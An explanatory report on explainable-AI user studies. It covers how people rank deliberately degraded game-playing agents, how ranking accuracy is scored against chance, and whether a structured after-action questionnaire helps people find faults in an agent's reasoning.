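# How reliably people rank AI agents when shown explanations, and how the study protocol affects the result

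## What it takes to rank AI agents, and how a ranking is scored

To rank AI agents, people watch several of them work and put them in order of quality. An agent here is an AI system that chooses actions or produces work over several steps, such as a program that plays a board game or a language model that uses software tools to finish a task. Researchers in explainable AI build displays that show why a system did what it did, and they use these rankings to test whether the displays help people judge agents.

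People need to rank AI agents when they have to choose one before much performance data exists. In *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022) give two hypothetical examples. Blair is shopping for a self-driving car and may find that the best one costs too much or will arrive late. Dillon, a software developer, is choosing a machine-learning model for an application and may pass over the benchmark leader because it is too expensive to run or its programming interface looks hard to use. Both may have to settle for a second or third choice, so they need to know how the alternatives compare as well as which system is best. They are roughly in the position of a sports coach who picks a starting side from drills and practice matches, before the season's statistics are available.

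An explanation is any display or text, other than the behaviour itself, that is meant to show why an agent acted as it did. A replay of a game doesn't count because it shows only behaviour, but a chart of the score the agent gave each square of the board before it moved does. Dodge and colleagues showed such charts to ten people who had to rank six game-playing agents.

The protocol is everything a study fixes about how people judge: the tutorial, the questionnaires, the time, what participants see and how they answer. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) gave 86 participants a researcher-led tutorial, showed them all the same games and allowed a fixed number of minutes for each game. Letting participants choose their own games and take as long as they liked would have changed the protocol, but not the agents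 or charts. One of the eight groups, the control group, saw no explanations. Without a control group, researchers can't tell how much the explanations contributed to a good result.

Researchers usually build the reference ranking, the order that a study treats as correct, from an automatic metric. An automatic metric is a score that a computer calculates without human judgement at the time of scoring, such as the share of games an agent wins. For example, Dodge and colleagues had every pair of their six agents play 1,000 games of an enlarged tic-tac-toe and ranked the agents by total wins.

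That order is reasonable, but it depends on who plays whom. When the researchers matched each agent against an opponent that moved at random, the fifth-placed agent won 81.4% of its games and the fourth-placed agent only 73.0%, so the two would change places on that metric. The order changes more when agents are judged by their tournament games against the weakest of the six. The third-placed agent won 778 of 1,000 such games, the fourth-placed agent won 858, and the fifth-placed agent won 909 (by subtraction from its total), which reverses the reference order. Someone who ranked these three agents this way would have good evidence for it, so a ranking is correct only by a stated measure. In research on question answering and translation, the human order of the systems is the reference, and researchers use it to evaluate the metrics.

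### Accepting, comparing, ordering

Researchers can ask people to make at least three kinds of judgment about agents. The simplest is whether to accept or reject a single agent for some purpose. Many real decisions take this form, but the answer is hard to score because someone has to decide how good is good enough. Two people can disagree about whether to accept an agent even if both have judged its performance correctly.

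Asking which of two agents is better removes most of that trouble, since a long series of trials can show the right answer. But a person who has understood nothing will still be right half the time by guessing. Suppose ten people each judge the same pair and eight get it right. Ten people guessing at random would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so even this result would leave some doubt about whether people had understood the agents.

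The third task is to order many agents. Dodge and colleagues proposed it for testing explanations because each answer contains more information. Six agents can be ordered in 720 ways, and each order ranks all fifteen pairs. The task also demands much more of participants. Seeing every pair play once takes fifteen games, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. People with limited time therefore have to infer much of the order from the games they did see, and Blair and Dillon might reasonably stop at a shortlist.

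All three tasks also require a stated quality to judge the agents on, because the fastest agent, the fairest and the one that wins most often may be three different agents.

### Total ranking loss

If a ranking is marked only as right or wrong, a person who swaps two nearly equal agents gets the same mark as one who reverses the whole list. Koujalgi and colleagues raise the same complaint about a related task, in which people predict an agent's next move on a board of 36 squares. Under right-or-wrong marking, a guess at the agent's second-best square earns no more credit than a guess at its thirteenth-best.

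Total ranking loss gives partial credit. For each agent, take the rank the person assigned, subtract the reference rank, drop the minus sign if there is one, and add up the results:

loss = Σ |assigned rank − reference rank|

For example, a person might rank six agents (A to F) in the order B, A, C, F, D, E, when the reference ranks A best.

| Agent | Reference rank | Assigned rank | Places off |
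|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| F | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The total is 6. A perfect order has a loss of 0, and the worst possible loss for n agents is n²/2, rounded down, which is 18 for six agents.

Dodge and colleagues call the measure "Margin Ranking Loss", but statisticians know it as Spearman's footrule, after the psychologist who used it around 1910. Ekhad and Zeilberger (2021), in *An Experimental (yet fully rigorous!) Study of a certain "Measure Of Disarray"*, describe how guests at a party in the mathematician Noga Alon's childhood home reinvented it to score their guesses at the Eurovision Song Contest. Every score was even, and Alon, who was twelve, proved that it had to be. The differences between the ranks add up to zero if one keeps the minus signs, because both lists contain the same ranks. Dropping a minus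 sign changes the sum by twice the number in question, so the total stays even. If participants gave complete orders without ties, an odd total loss in a results table is therefore a mistake.

A cruder score is the exact-rank count, the number of agents a person put in exactly the right place. Dodge and colleagues call it the "pigeonhole score". In the example above it is 1, for agent C. The count is easy to understand, but one mistake can reduce it to 0. If a person puts the best agent last and orders the rest correctly (B, C, D, E, F, A), every agent is out of place, although ten of the fifteen pairs are in the right order. The loss for that ranking is 10, five places for A and one for each of the others.

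Different mistakes can also produce the same loss. Someone who swaps A with B and C with D has a loss of 4, with two agents in the right place. Swapping only A with C also gives a loss of 4 and leaves four agents in the right place, but the swapped agents are two ranks apart instead of one.

### What guessing would score

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what a person would score by ranking the agents at random. A random ranking is equally likely to put an agent at any rank. With six agents, there are 36 combinations of reference rank and assigned rank, and the distances between the two ranks add up to 70. Each agent is therefore off by an average of 70/36, or a little under two places, and the average total for all six is about 11.7. For n agents, the average total is (n² − 1)/3. Ekhad and Zeilberger credit this formula, and one for the spread, to Persi Diaconis and Ron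 Graham. For six agents, the standard deviation of the total is about 3.5.

Entry *A062869* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) counts how many orders produce each possible loss, which also gives the exact chances. For six agents, the counts and the percentages calculated from them are as follows.

| Total ranking loss | Orders out of 720 | Chance of this loss or a smaller one |
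|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 18 | 3.3% |
| 6 | 46 | 9.7% |
| 8 | 93 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 137 | 41.7% |
| 12 | 148 | 62.2% |
| 14 | 136 | 81.1% |
| 16 | 100 | 95.0% |
| 18 | 36 | 100% |

A single person with a loss of 4 has done as well as a guesser would about once in thirty tries. That is slightly stronger evidence against guessing than eight out of ten people getting one pair right. A loss of 6, as in the worked example, is suggestive, and a loss of 10 is hard to distinguish from luck.

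These figures apply only to six agents. A loss of 4 or less occurs in 11 of the 24 possible orders of four agents, but in only 32 of the 5,040 possible orders of seven. Raw losses are therefore not comparable between studies with different numbers of agents.

On the exact-rank count, a person who guesses at random gets one agent right on average, however many agents there are, because each of n agents has a 1-in-n chance of landing in its own place. With six agents, a guesser gets none right 37% of the time, exactly one right 37% of the time, and three or more right about 8% of the time. Nobody can score exactly five, because if five agents are in their correct places, the sixth must be too.

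A loss well below chance shows that a group has learned something about the agents, but not necessarily from the explanations. Participants who watch games can see which agents win, and could comfortably beat the chance loss of 11.7 without looking at any chart. Only a comparison with people who weren't shown the explanations can establish whether the group learned from them.

Many studies report a rank correlation instead of a loss. It ranges from −1, when one order is the reverse of the other, to 1, when the two are identical, and guessing scores 0 on average. Kendall's version subtracts the number of pairs in the wrong order from the number in the right order, then divides by the total number of pairs. The worked example has twelve pairs right and three wrong, which gives 9/15, or 0.6. Spearman's version uses the squared differences in rank and gives 0.77 for the same answer, so it matters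 which version a study used.

Loss and Kendall's correlation mostly lead to the same conclusion. The loss is always between one and two times the number of wrongly ordered pairs. *A Weighted Generalization of the Graham-Diaconis Inequality for Ranked List Similarity* (2018) extends this result to lists in which some items count for more than others. For long lists in random order, Ekhad and Zeilberger put the correlation between the two measures at about 0.95. The measures differ mainly on bad answers. The order D, E, F, A, B, C has the worst possible loss, 18, the same as a complete reversal, but it keeps six of the fifteen pairs in the right order, so its Kendall correlation is only −0.2.

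### What "reliable" can mean

Saying that people's rankings are reliable can mean that different people give the same order, that one person would give the same order again, or that the order matches the reference. Researchers test these claims in different ways, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

Agreement between people is the easiest to check because it needs no reference. Checking whether a participant gives the same answer twice is harder, because someone who sees the same agents under the same names may remember their earlier answer. The researcher therefore has to disguise the agents before asking again. Changing the question can also change the answer. In the study by Dodge and colleagues, the ten participants rated both players' expertise after each game and ranked all the agents at the end. Their averaged ratings followed the reference more closely than their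 final rankings did.

Agreement does not establish accuracy, because people can share a cause of error. In the tournament described above, the third-placed agent beat the fourth-placed one in 526 of 1,000 games and lost the other 474. If a study shows every participant the same single game between these two, there is a 47% chance that the weaker agent wins it, and participants who go by the result will then all make the same mistake. They would agree perfectly, and adding more participants would not help. Showing everyone the same games is otherwise sensible, because it keeps differences in what people saw from affecting the comparison between groups. A chart that makes a weak agent look thoughtful could also mislead a whole group.

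If two participants' orders are far apart, at least one of them must have a high loss. Total ranking loss can measure the distance between any two orders, and the distance between two participants' orders can never exceed the sum of their losses against the reference. If their orders are 10 apart, their losses add up to at least 10, and since losses are even, one of them must have a loss of 6 or more. Blair and Dillon have no reference to consult, but if two advisers give them very different orders, they can conclude that at least one is badly wrong, though matching orders could also both be wrong.

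## Ten people rank six altered game-playing agents

Unlike Blair and Dillon, the ten people in the study by Dodge and colleagues ranked agents for which a reference order existed, though they did not see it until they had handed in their answers. The agents were small neural networks that played a board game. The researchers wanted to see how people go about ranking. Ten participants are too few for firm statistics, but the researchers published every participant's errors and the results of every pairing, which is enough to check how well people ranked the agents and how much they could have learned without explanations.

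### The game and the agents

The game extends tic-tac-toe to a nine-by-four board. Players take turns placing an X or an O, and the first to get four in a row wins. All the participants knew tic-tac-toe, so the rules were quick to teach, and the games were short enough for one person to watch several agents. StarCraft, a strategy game researchers use more often for studies like this, would have required experienced viewers and 15 to 60 minutes per game.

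The researchers first trained one agent. Its neural network takes the board as input and estimates, for each of the 36 squares, the chance that a move there leads to a win, a loss or a draw. A square's score is the win chance minus the loss chance, so it runs from −1 to 1. The agent then picks a square at random, heavily favouring those with the highest scores, so the same two agents can play a different game each time.

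To produce training data for the network, the researchers played ten random games to the end from each available move and recorded the proportions of wins, losses and draws. Dodge (2022), whose dissertation *Explanations and Processes to Enable Humans to Assess AI* includes the study as a chapter, notes that ten games is very few, which makes the estimates noisy. After 125,000 training games against an opponent that moved at random, the agent beat that opponent 98.2% of the time. It was far from optimal, but its scores were accurate enough to make sense to a viewer.

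The other five were mutated agents, copies of the first that the researchers had deliberately made worse. For each copy, they added random numbers to every weight in one layer of the network. They drew these numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, whose standard deviation set the noise level. Six layers and four noise levels (0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10) gave 24 mutated agents, from which the researchers chose five of graded strength. Each agent played 5,000 games in the round-robin tournament that supplied the reference ranking.

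| Agent | Noise (standard deviation) | Layer | Tournament wins | Wins against a random player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | 4,470 | 98.2% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 3,811 | 94.2% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 3 | 2,712 | 92.9% |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 2,017 | 73.0% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 1,474 | 81.4% |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 503 | 48.0% |

How badly an agent plays depends on which layer the noise is added to, as well as how much is added. An agent with noise of 1 in layer 5 still won two games in five, while one with the same noise in layer 1 played no better than chance. In a smaller network, Dodge found roughly the opposite pattern, with the layers near the output more sensitive. Researchers who use this method therefore still need a tournament to measure how well each mutated agent plays.

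The idea comes from mutation testing in software engineering. Programmers insert small faults into working code, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and count how many their tests catch. In the ranking study, a person given explanations takes the place of the tests. The method takes little compute because nobody has to train a new network for each agent. The whole project ran on two or three desktop computers for several days.

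Dodge also tried other ways to produce agents of varying quality, such as saving copies at different stages of training and training agents against a single opponent until they overfitted to it. Another method was to tamper with particular squares, for example so that an agent always treated them as occupied by its opponent. Some of these faults are more like those that arise in practice than random noise is. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that random noise may be a poor model of the systematic errors of real systems, so success at spotting mutated agents may not carry over to real systems.

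### Three displays of the same scores

All three explanations plot the scores that the network gave to the squares, and they differ only in layout.

- *Scores Through-Time* adds a column for each decision. The column contains 36 small rectangles, one per square, placed higher or lower according to the score, with the chosen square in the agent's colour. A viewer can see whether the agent took one of its top-scoring squares and whether its scores rose or fell during the game.
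- *Scores On-the-Board* has 36 small charts arranged like the board. Each chart traces the score of one square from the first decision to the latest.
- *Scores Best-to-Worst* sorts the 36 scores for each decision from highest to lowest and draws them as a descending series. The latest decision is in colour and earlier ones are in shades of grey.

The displays show which squares the network scored highly, but not what in the position produced those scores. A mutated agent's display comes from its damaged network. To use the display, a viewer has to know the game well enough to notice a score that makes no sense, such as a very low score for a square that would block the opponent's winning move. The displays cover only the agent playing X.

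### The session

The researchers recruited participants with flyers around the community, and the participants came to the lab one at a time. They were six women and four men, aged 20 to 68, and only two had a background in computer science.

Each session began with a tutorial on the game, the agents and the displays. Participants then filled out questionnaires about themselves and went through the first two steps of After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI), which cover the rules and the agents' objectives. AAR/AI is a fixed series of questions, adapted from army debriefings, that a person answers while assessing an agent. The evidence that it helps comes from a separate experiment.

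The participant then had two hours to rank the agents, which the interface identified only by randomly assigned colours. They chose two agents and stepped through a game move by move while thinking aloud. After the game, they wrote on a paper form what had happened, what was good, bad or interesting, whether the explanation helped them understand the agent's actions, and what they would change about its decisions. They also rated both agents from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert).

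The researcher then asked participants whether they were ready to rank the agents or wanted another game and, if they wanted another, which two agents should play. Participants kept the forms and could use them as notes. After they chose a final order, the researcher interviewed them briefly, paid them $20 and showed them the reference ranking.

The protocol fixed the questions, but participants chose which pairs to watch, how many games to see and which display to use. The researcher asked them to try any display they had ignored, but one participant still refused to use *Scores On-the-Board* because they found it too busy. The team also made small changes to the interface during data collection, including adding a slider for rewinding games, so the ten participants did not all use the same version.

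### How well they ranked the agents

Dodge and colleagues label the participants P01 to P10 and list how far each person misplaced each agent. Those errors are enough to reconstruct all ten rankings.

| Participant | Order given, best first | Total ranking loss | Exact-rank count |
|---|---|---|---|
| P01 | 1, 2, 5, 3, 6, 4 | 6 | 2 |
| P02 | 1, 2, 5, 4, 3, 6 | 4 | 4 |
| P03 | 1, 3, 2, 5, 4, 6 | 4 | 2 |
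| P04 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0 | 6 |
| P05 | 1, 3, 5, 2, 4, 6 | 6 | 2 |
| P06 | 2, 1, 4, 3, 5, 6 | 4 | 2 |
| P07 | 2, 1, 4, 3, 5, 6 | 4 | 2 |
| P08 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 4 | 4 | 3 |
| P09 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0 | 6 |
| P10 | 2, 3, 4, 1, 6, 5 | 8 | 0 |

The published table gives P05 a total loss of 4, but that person's individual errors add up to 6. The printed total is almost certainly a mistake, because two averages elsewhere in the paper are correct only if the total is 6. Correcting it raises the group's mean loss from 3.8 to 4.0.

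Both figures are far below the 11.7 expected from guessing. Two people ranked the agents perfectly, and seven of the ten had a loss of 4 or less. Guessing gives a loss that low about once in thirty tries. Only P10's ranking, with a loss of 8, could easily have been luck. On average, participants put 2.9 agents in exactly the right place, compared with 1 expected from guessing.

The participants were most accurate at the two ends of the ranking. Seven of the ten placed agent 1 correctly, and seven placed agent 6 correctly. Five were right about agent 2, four about agent 5, and only three each about agents 3 and 4. One participant, P09, told the researcher that the "middle guys are a little fussier".

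Part of this pattern would appear even if every agent were equally hard to judge. The best agent can only be ranked too low and the worst only too high, while a middle agent can be ranked too high or too low and has close rivals on both sides. Checking whether people ordered neighbouring agents correctly is therefore useful.

| Neighbouring agents | Gap in tournament wins | Better agent's wins in their 1,000 games | People who ordered them correctly |
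|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 659 | 726 | 7 of 10 |
| 2 and 3 | 1,099 | 668 | 8 of 10 |
| 3 and 4 | 695 | 526 | 7 of 10 |
| 4 and 5 | 543 | 592 | 5 of 10 |
| 5 and 6 | 971 | 909 | 9 of 10 |

Seven of the ten participants put agents 3 and 4 in the right order, although this pair looks like the hardest when judged by the number of exact ranks people got right. Participants did no better than chance at ordering agents 4 and 5. Accuracy rose roughly with the gap in tournament wins between the two agents, from five people correct at the smallest gap to eight or nine at the two largest.

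### Many games or few

Participants had two hours, so they had to choose between watching more games and watching each game more carefully. Judging by the interface logs, the number of games each person watched ranged from about five to 34. Four participants (P04, P07, P08 and P09) watched many games, with a median of 13 games and a little over three minutes for each. Five watched fewer games and spent longer on each, and one watched few games without spending long on them.

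The people who watched many games had a mean loss of 2, and both perfect rankings came from this group. The five who studied a few games closely had a mean loss of 5.6, or 5.2 using the misprinted total for P05. Those who watched many games put an average of one pair out of fifteen in the wrong order, compared with three for those who studied a few closely.

This is suggestive, but the groups are tiny. If the same nine losses were split at random into groups of four and five, the group of four would average 2 or less about 5% of the time. The participants also chose their own approach, so the study can't separate the effect of watching more games from other differences between the people who watched more and those who watched fewer. People who worked quickly, for example, may also have been better at the game or more confident with computers.

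There is still good reason to expect more games to help, because the weaker agent sometimes wins. The published results imply that the lower-ranked agent wins about 2.4 of the 15 games in a round robin, or 16%. Someone who watches five games, drawn evenly from all the pairings, has nearly a 60% chance of seeing at least one such upset and little chance of recognizing it.

P10 seems to have been misled by the only game they watched with agent 1. Agent 1 lost that game to agent 3, and P10 ranked it fourth. (The paper's text gives this rank as third, but only fourth is consistent with the listed errors.) P10 remarked on wanting to see the agent once more. P04 saw agent 6 beat agent 1, a rarer result that happens in about one game in forty. But P04 watched 34 games, including four others in which agent 1 beat agent 6, and ranked all the agents correctly.

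The choice of pairings mattered as well as the number of games. P04 and P10 looked for the best agent first and tested it against several opponents, while P01, P03 and P05 spread their attention fairly evenly. P06 ran parallel games against the same opponent and advanced all of them two moves at a time, switching between agents 357 times. This was a well-controlled comparison, because the opponent and the stage of the game were the same for every agent. But the form appeared at the end of each game, which probably interrupted the comparison, since P06 would naturally have stopped at the end of a round of comparisons.

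Keeping records helped one person and misled another. P09 drew a diagram of each agent's opponents and results, used it to find missing pairings, and finished with a perfect ranking. P08 listed only the winners, and late in the session thought agent 6 had no wins because it had hardly played. Agent 6 had actually appeared in three of the seven games P08 had watched by then.

### Did the explanations help?

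The study can't answer this because it had no control group. The researchers withheld aggregate statistics such as win rates because these would have revealed the reference ranking, but participants saw who won each game and could keep their own tally.

Participants could have ranked the agents fairly accurately just by counting wins. If someone watched each of the fifteen pairings once, ranked the agents by number of wins and broke ties at random, a normal approximation based on the published results suggests that they would put a little under two pairs in the wrong order on average. The ten participants averaged 2.1. Most of them watched fewer than fifteen games, so their win counts would have been less accurate, but the people who watched the fewest games also produced worse rankings. Overall, the participants were about as accurate as one would expect if they mostly counted wins, perhaps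 with some attention to obvious blunders.

The behaviour of the most accurate group, the four people who watched many games, also supports this. Only one of them wrote anything on the forms that the researchers classified as interpreting an explanation. When the form asked what in the explanation had helped, members of this group declined to answer or wrote "Nothing" an average of three times each. They moved the cursor over the displays and appeared to look at them, so they may have used them without being able to say how. P04 had *Scores Through-Time* on screen for 98% of the session, but one of the displays was always on screen, so that figure shows which display P04 preferred, not how much P04 relied on it.

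Other participants' remarks show that the displays influenced some judgments, sometimes improving them and sometimes making them worse. P09 correctly ranked agent 3 above agent 4 because agent 3's decisions, as shown in the graphs, made sense. P01 concluded from *Scores On-the-Board* that agent 3 kept giving bad scores to obvious defensive moves. That may well have been true, but P01 ranked agent 3 below agent 5, even though agent 3 beats agent 5 in 913 of 1,000 games. P06 first thought that a steep slope in *Scores Best-to-Worst* indicated a good agent, and dropped this theory only after seeing how the slopes changed over several moves.

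P01's mistake shows that this kind of explanation can reveal a real flaw without showing how often it makes the agent lose. The noise in Agent 3's network was bound to give it flaws, but the agents below it had flaws too. To rank agents, people need to know how much each flaw matters, and the games may be a better guide to that than the scores.

The best case for the displays concerns pairs that no feasible number of games could separate. Agents 3 and 4 split their 1,000 games 526 to 474. For a series of games between them to have a 95% chance of putting agent 3 ahead, its length would have to be about

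n = (1.645 × 0.5 / 0.026)² ≈ 1,000 games,

where 0.026 is the amount by which agent 3's win rate exceeds one half. So even the researchers' own 1,000 games between these two barely settle the matter. Games against the whole field separate them much sooner, because agent 3 does far better than agent 4 against agents 1, 2 and 5. About twelve full round robins would be enough, with a little over 100 games that involve one or both of the two agents.

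Seven of the ten participants ranked agent 3 above agent 4, though none of them watched anything close to 100 games. The displays may not be the reason, because ten people tossing coins would get seven or more right about 17% of the time, and participants could also judge the quality of the moves on the board without looking at any scores. Koujalgi and colleagues later used this game in a study that did have a control group.

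### When the reference is the problem

Participants split evenly over agents 4 and 5, which also swap places when the agents are ranked by their win rates against a random player. Agent 5 beat the random player more often, but agent 4 won their direct games 592 to 408. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for either result. Each agent played 1,000 games against the random player, and the difference in their win rates is more than four times its standard error.

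Agent 4 won 543 more tournament games than agent 5, and 387 of those came from games against agent 3, which agent 4 beat 474 times and agent 5 only 87 times. Agent 5 did slightly better against agents 1, 2 and 6 combined. Without agent 3 in the tournament, agent 4 would still have finished ahead of agent 5 because of the games between the two, but by only 156 wins.

Six participants misplaced agent 5, and five of them ranked it too high, above agent 4. This is the most common error in the study by the reference ranking, but it would have been correct if the researchers had ranked the agents by their results against a random player. Participants watched games among the six agents, so a tournament among the six is the more natural standard. Still, they could easily have put agent 5 above agent 4 in good faith, especially if they never saw agent 4 play agent 3. The instructions asked them to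 rank the agents from "best" to "worst" without defining these words as total wins in the tournament.

### Ratings along the way

Participants also gave ratings after each game, and averaging these gives a second ranking. The averages were highest for agent 1 and lowest for agent 6, and they followed the reference order more closely than the final rankings did. Dodge and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers might do better to collect judgments during the task, or both during and after it, than to rely on a single ranking at the end.

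This could work because people give a rating while the game is fresh, whereas a final ranking draws on up to two hours of memory and notes, which can lead to confusion like P08's about agent 6. Rating an agent also doesn't require comparing it directly with one the person saw an hour earlier. But the rating probably depends on the opponent, since a mediocre agent can look like an expert against agent 6.

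However, the published comparison is not quite fair to the final rankings. The researchers averaged the ratings, which cancels out some individual mistakes, but judged the final rankings by counting how many people placed each agent in exactly the right position. Averaging the final ranks too gives 1.5, 2.0, 3.2, 4.3, 4.3 and 5.7 for agents 1 to 6, which matches the reference order except for a tie between agents 4 and 5. Some of the ratings' apparent advantage may therefore come from averaging rather than from when people gave them. Testing this would require turning each person's ratings into a ranking and calculating its loss.

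The average ranks also show how much more accurate a group can be than its members. Eight of the ten participants made mistakes, but most of the mistakes were in different directions and cancelled out. Averaging couldn't remove the tendency to overrate agent 5 because many participants shared it.

### Explanation resolution

Dodge and colleagues introduced the ranking task to measure what they call explanation resolution, the smallest difference in quality between agents that an explanation lets people detect. The term comes from microscopy, where resolution is the shortest distance at which an observer can still tell two points apart. Almost any explanation would let people tell a beginner from an expert, and watching a single game might be enough. Telling two experts apart would take an explanation with high resolution, and if the agents are close enough in quality, perhaps no explanation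 would help.

To show one way to calculate explanation resolution, the researchers grouped participants by the displays they had used, counting a display only if the person had used it at least half as much as the one they used most. They took each group's average loss as its explanation resolution, with a lower loss meaning a higher resolution.

| Displays used | Participants | Mean total ranking loss |
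|---|---|---|
| Through-Time | P03, P04, P05, P07 | 3.5 |
| Best-to-Worst | P06 | 4 |
| Through-Time and Best-to-Worst | P02 | 4 |
| On-the-Board and Best-to-Worst | P01 | 6 |
| All three | P08, P09, P10 | 4 |

Taken at face value, *Scores Through-Time* had the highest resolution and the combination of the other two displays had the lowest. The researchers stress that the calculation is only a demonstration and that they didn't design the study for statistical comparisons. Three of the five groups consist of one person, and participants sorted themselves into groups by their own preferences. The top result depends on P04, who watched 34 games. Without P04, the mean loss for *Scores Through-Time* is 4.7, which is worse than the mean loss for three of the other four groups.

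A proper comparison would randomly assign people to every combination of displays, including none, which means eight groups for three displays. The researchers recommend this full design because half of their participants stayed with one display for ten minutes or more before switching, and two others switched rapidly back and forth. An experiment that gave each person only one display would miss any benefit from combining them. Dodge describes a follow-up in which people ranked four agents using different combinations of displays, which was difficult because the agents were close in quality.

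Average loss is also a loose measure of resolution in the microscopists' sense, because it depends on the number of agents and how far apart they are, and doesn't show the smallest gap people could detect. The results for neighbouring pairs come closer. Five of the ten participants got the order right at a gap of 543 tournament wins out of 5,000 games, seven at gaps of 659 and 695, and eight or nine at gaps of about 1,000. With a threshold of seven people out of ten, the resolution would be about 600 or 700 wins. This estimate is very rough with only ten people, and it describes what they could tell apart with the games and the displays together. The resolution of the displays alone would be the improvement over what people could tell apart from the games, which nobody measured in this study.

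## Does a structured questionnaire help people judge an agent?

All ten participants in the ranking study answered the AAR/AI questions, so the study can't show whether the questions improved anyone's judgment. The same Oregon State University research group tested AAR/AI in another experiment, with 65 people and a different game. Those participants looked for faults in a single agent, so the experiment provides only indirect evidence about ranking.

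### From army debriefing to AAR/AI

The U.S. Army devised the after-action review in the mid-1970s to give soldiers feedback after training. A leader collects records of the exercise, restates its objectives and asks the group open-ended questions about what happened. Once the group agrees on an account, it discusses what went wrong and plans what to do differently. Fire crews, transport services and medical trainers later adopted the method.

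Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”*, adapted the After-Action Review, a military debriefing method, for one person judging an AI agent. They worried that without a set procedure, people would judge the same agent differently only because they had used different methods. The group had also found that explanations alone did not reliably help. *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 124 people tried to predict an agent's choices with different sets of explanations or none, and no set was clearly best. The researchers came to think that participants had to work out how to use the explanations while still trying to understand the agent.

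AAR/AI has seven steps. The questions below paraphrase those that Mai and colleagues used.

| Step | What happens | What the participant answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the rules | The researcher explains the game, the display and the task | Nothing yet |
| 2. Explain the objective | The researcher explains what the agent is trying to achieve | Nothing yet |
| 3. Review what was supposed to happen | The participant makes a prediction | What should happen in the next three rounds? |
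| 4. Identify what happened | The participant watches those rounds | What actually happened? |
| 5. Examine why | The participant notes anything good, bad or interesting, then sees the explanation | Why did the rounds go that way, and why did the agent act as it did? |
| 6. Formalise what was learned from the decision | The participant judges the decision | Would you let the agent make decisions like this for you, and what would you change? |
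| 7. Formalise what was learned overall | The participant fills out a final questionnaire | What went well, what didn't, and what should change next time? |

Participants repeat steps 3 to 6 throughout the game. They make their prediction before the agent moves so that they will think about the right move instead of going along with whatever the agent does. However, Dodge and colleagues say they did not measure the effect of this step separately.

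There is some evidence that after-action reviews work for people. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) cites a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) of 61 studies by Keiser and Arthur, and reports that the overall effect was moderate. But an army review is meant to improve its participants' performance. An agent learns nothing from an AAR/AI session, and the person answering the questions only has to judge it correctly. Reviews could therefore improve soldiers' performance without helping people judge someone else's work.

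### What two small studies changed

Mai and colleagues first tried the procedure on 11 students, who watched an agent play a custom game built in StarCraft II. Two players buy buildings that produce troops, which march down one of two lanes and fight without further orders. A player wins by destroying either of the opponent's two bases. The agent chooses its purchases with a search tree, which maps its possible moves, the opponent's likely replies and the resulting positions. The explanation was a drawing of part of that tree.

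Many of the students said that the questions kept their thinking organized or logical. One said they didn't help, and some found them repetitive. Different questions also drew different kinds of comment. After the prediction question, 71 of the 122 coded remarks were about what could happen. After the question about changes, 56 of 114 were about how to get a better result. Mai and colleagues count this variety as a strength, but it's unsurprising that people suggest improvements when asked for them.

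None of this shows that the students' judgments were accurate. Several became sure that the agent was following a long-term plan, but the agent looked only two rounds ahead, and the drawings could not have shown such a plan. People asked why an agent did something will usually give a reason, whether or not they know the real one.

For the second study, with 22 students, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues replaced the drawings with interactive software. In step 6, they dropped the questions about letting the agent decide on the participant's behalf and kept only the one about changes. Instead of asking about every third decision, they asked about seven that had a large effect on the game. All the students used AAR/AI, and the study compared two displays. The 11 students who could explore the search tree in depth made 48 statements that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 from the 11 who saw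 only its top level. However, 10 of the 21 students with usable screen recordings only panned and zoomed the tree.

Neither study had a group that worked without AAR/AI. The researchers still saw signs that the procedure made people search more consistently. For the controlled experiment, they added a box where participants could label each problem they found.

### Sixty-five people look for faults

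In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) recruited people who had played strategy games for at least ten hours and had never taken a class in AI or machine learning. The researchers used coin tosses to assign 33 participants to the AAR/AI group and 32 to the control group. Participants took part over video calls because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

Both groups watched the same agent lose the same game and saw the same explanations. The replay paused at two decisions, and participants spent between 10 and 40 minutes on each, looking for problems in the agent's search tree.

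The control group also did most of steps 1 to 4 of AAR/AI. Its members had the tutorial, predicted the agent's next action and described what the agent had just done. The AAR/AI group also explained why they thought the agent had acted that way and what they would change. They answered similar questions about every problem they reported and could give each one a label. They had to finish each row of the tree before moving to another, while the control group could move freely. The experiment therefore tests the combined effect of the later questions, the labels and the row rule, and provides little evidence about the tutorial or the prediction.

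The researchers needed indisputable faults to score the answers against. They wrote scripts to search the agent's predictions for impossibilities, such as a damaged base regaining health, and checked the results by hand. They chose ten faults, five at each decision, and labelled half as errors about the next position and half as errors about who would win. Pilot participants had rarely noticed the subtler faults, so the researchers exaggerated nine of the ten. In one case, they made the agent predict 21 marines in a lane where its buildings could have supplied only four.

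A participant could earn two points for each fault, one for marking the right place and one for describing what was wrong, with half a point for a partial description. Recall was the share of the 20 available points that the participant earned. Precision was the points earned divided by twice the number of reports. For example, someone who sent eight reports and fully identified two faults would have 4 points, a recall of 20% and a precision of 25%. Reporting the same fault again earned nothing and lowered precision.

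| Average per participant | With AAR/AI | Control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem reports | 13.2 | 6.3 | below 0.0001 |
| Recall | 23.3% | 8.0% | below 0.0001 |
| Precision | 17.9% | 11.6% | 0.046 |

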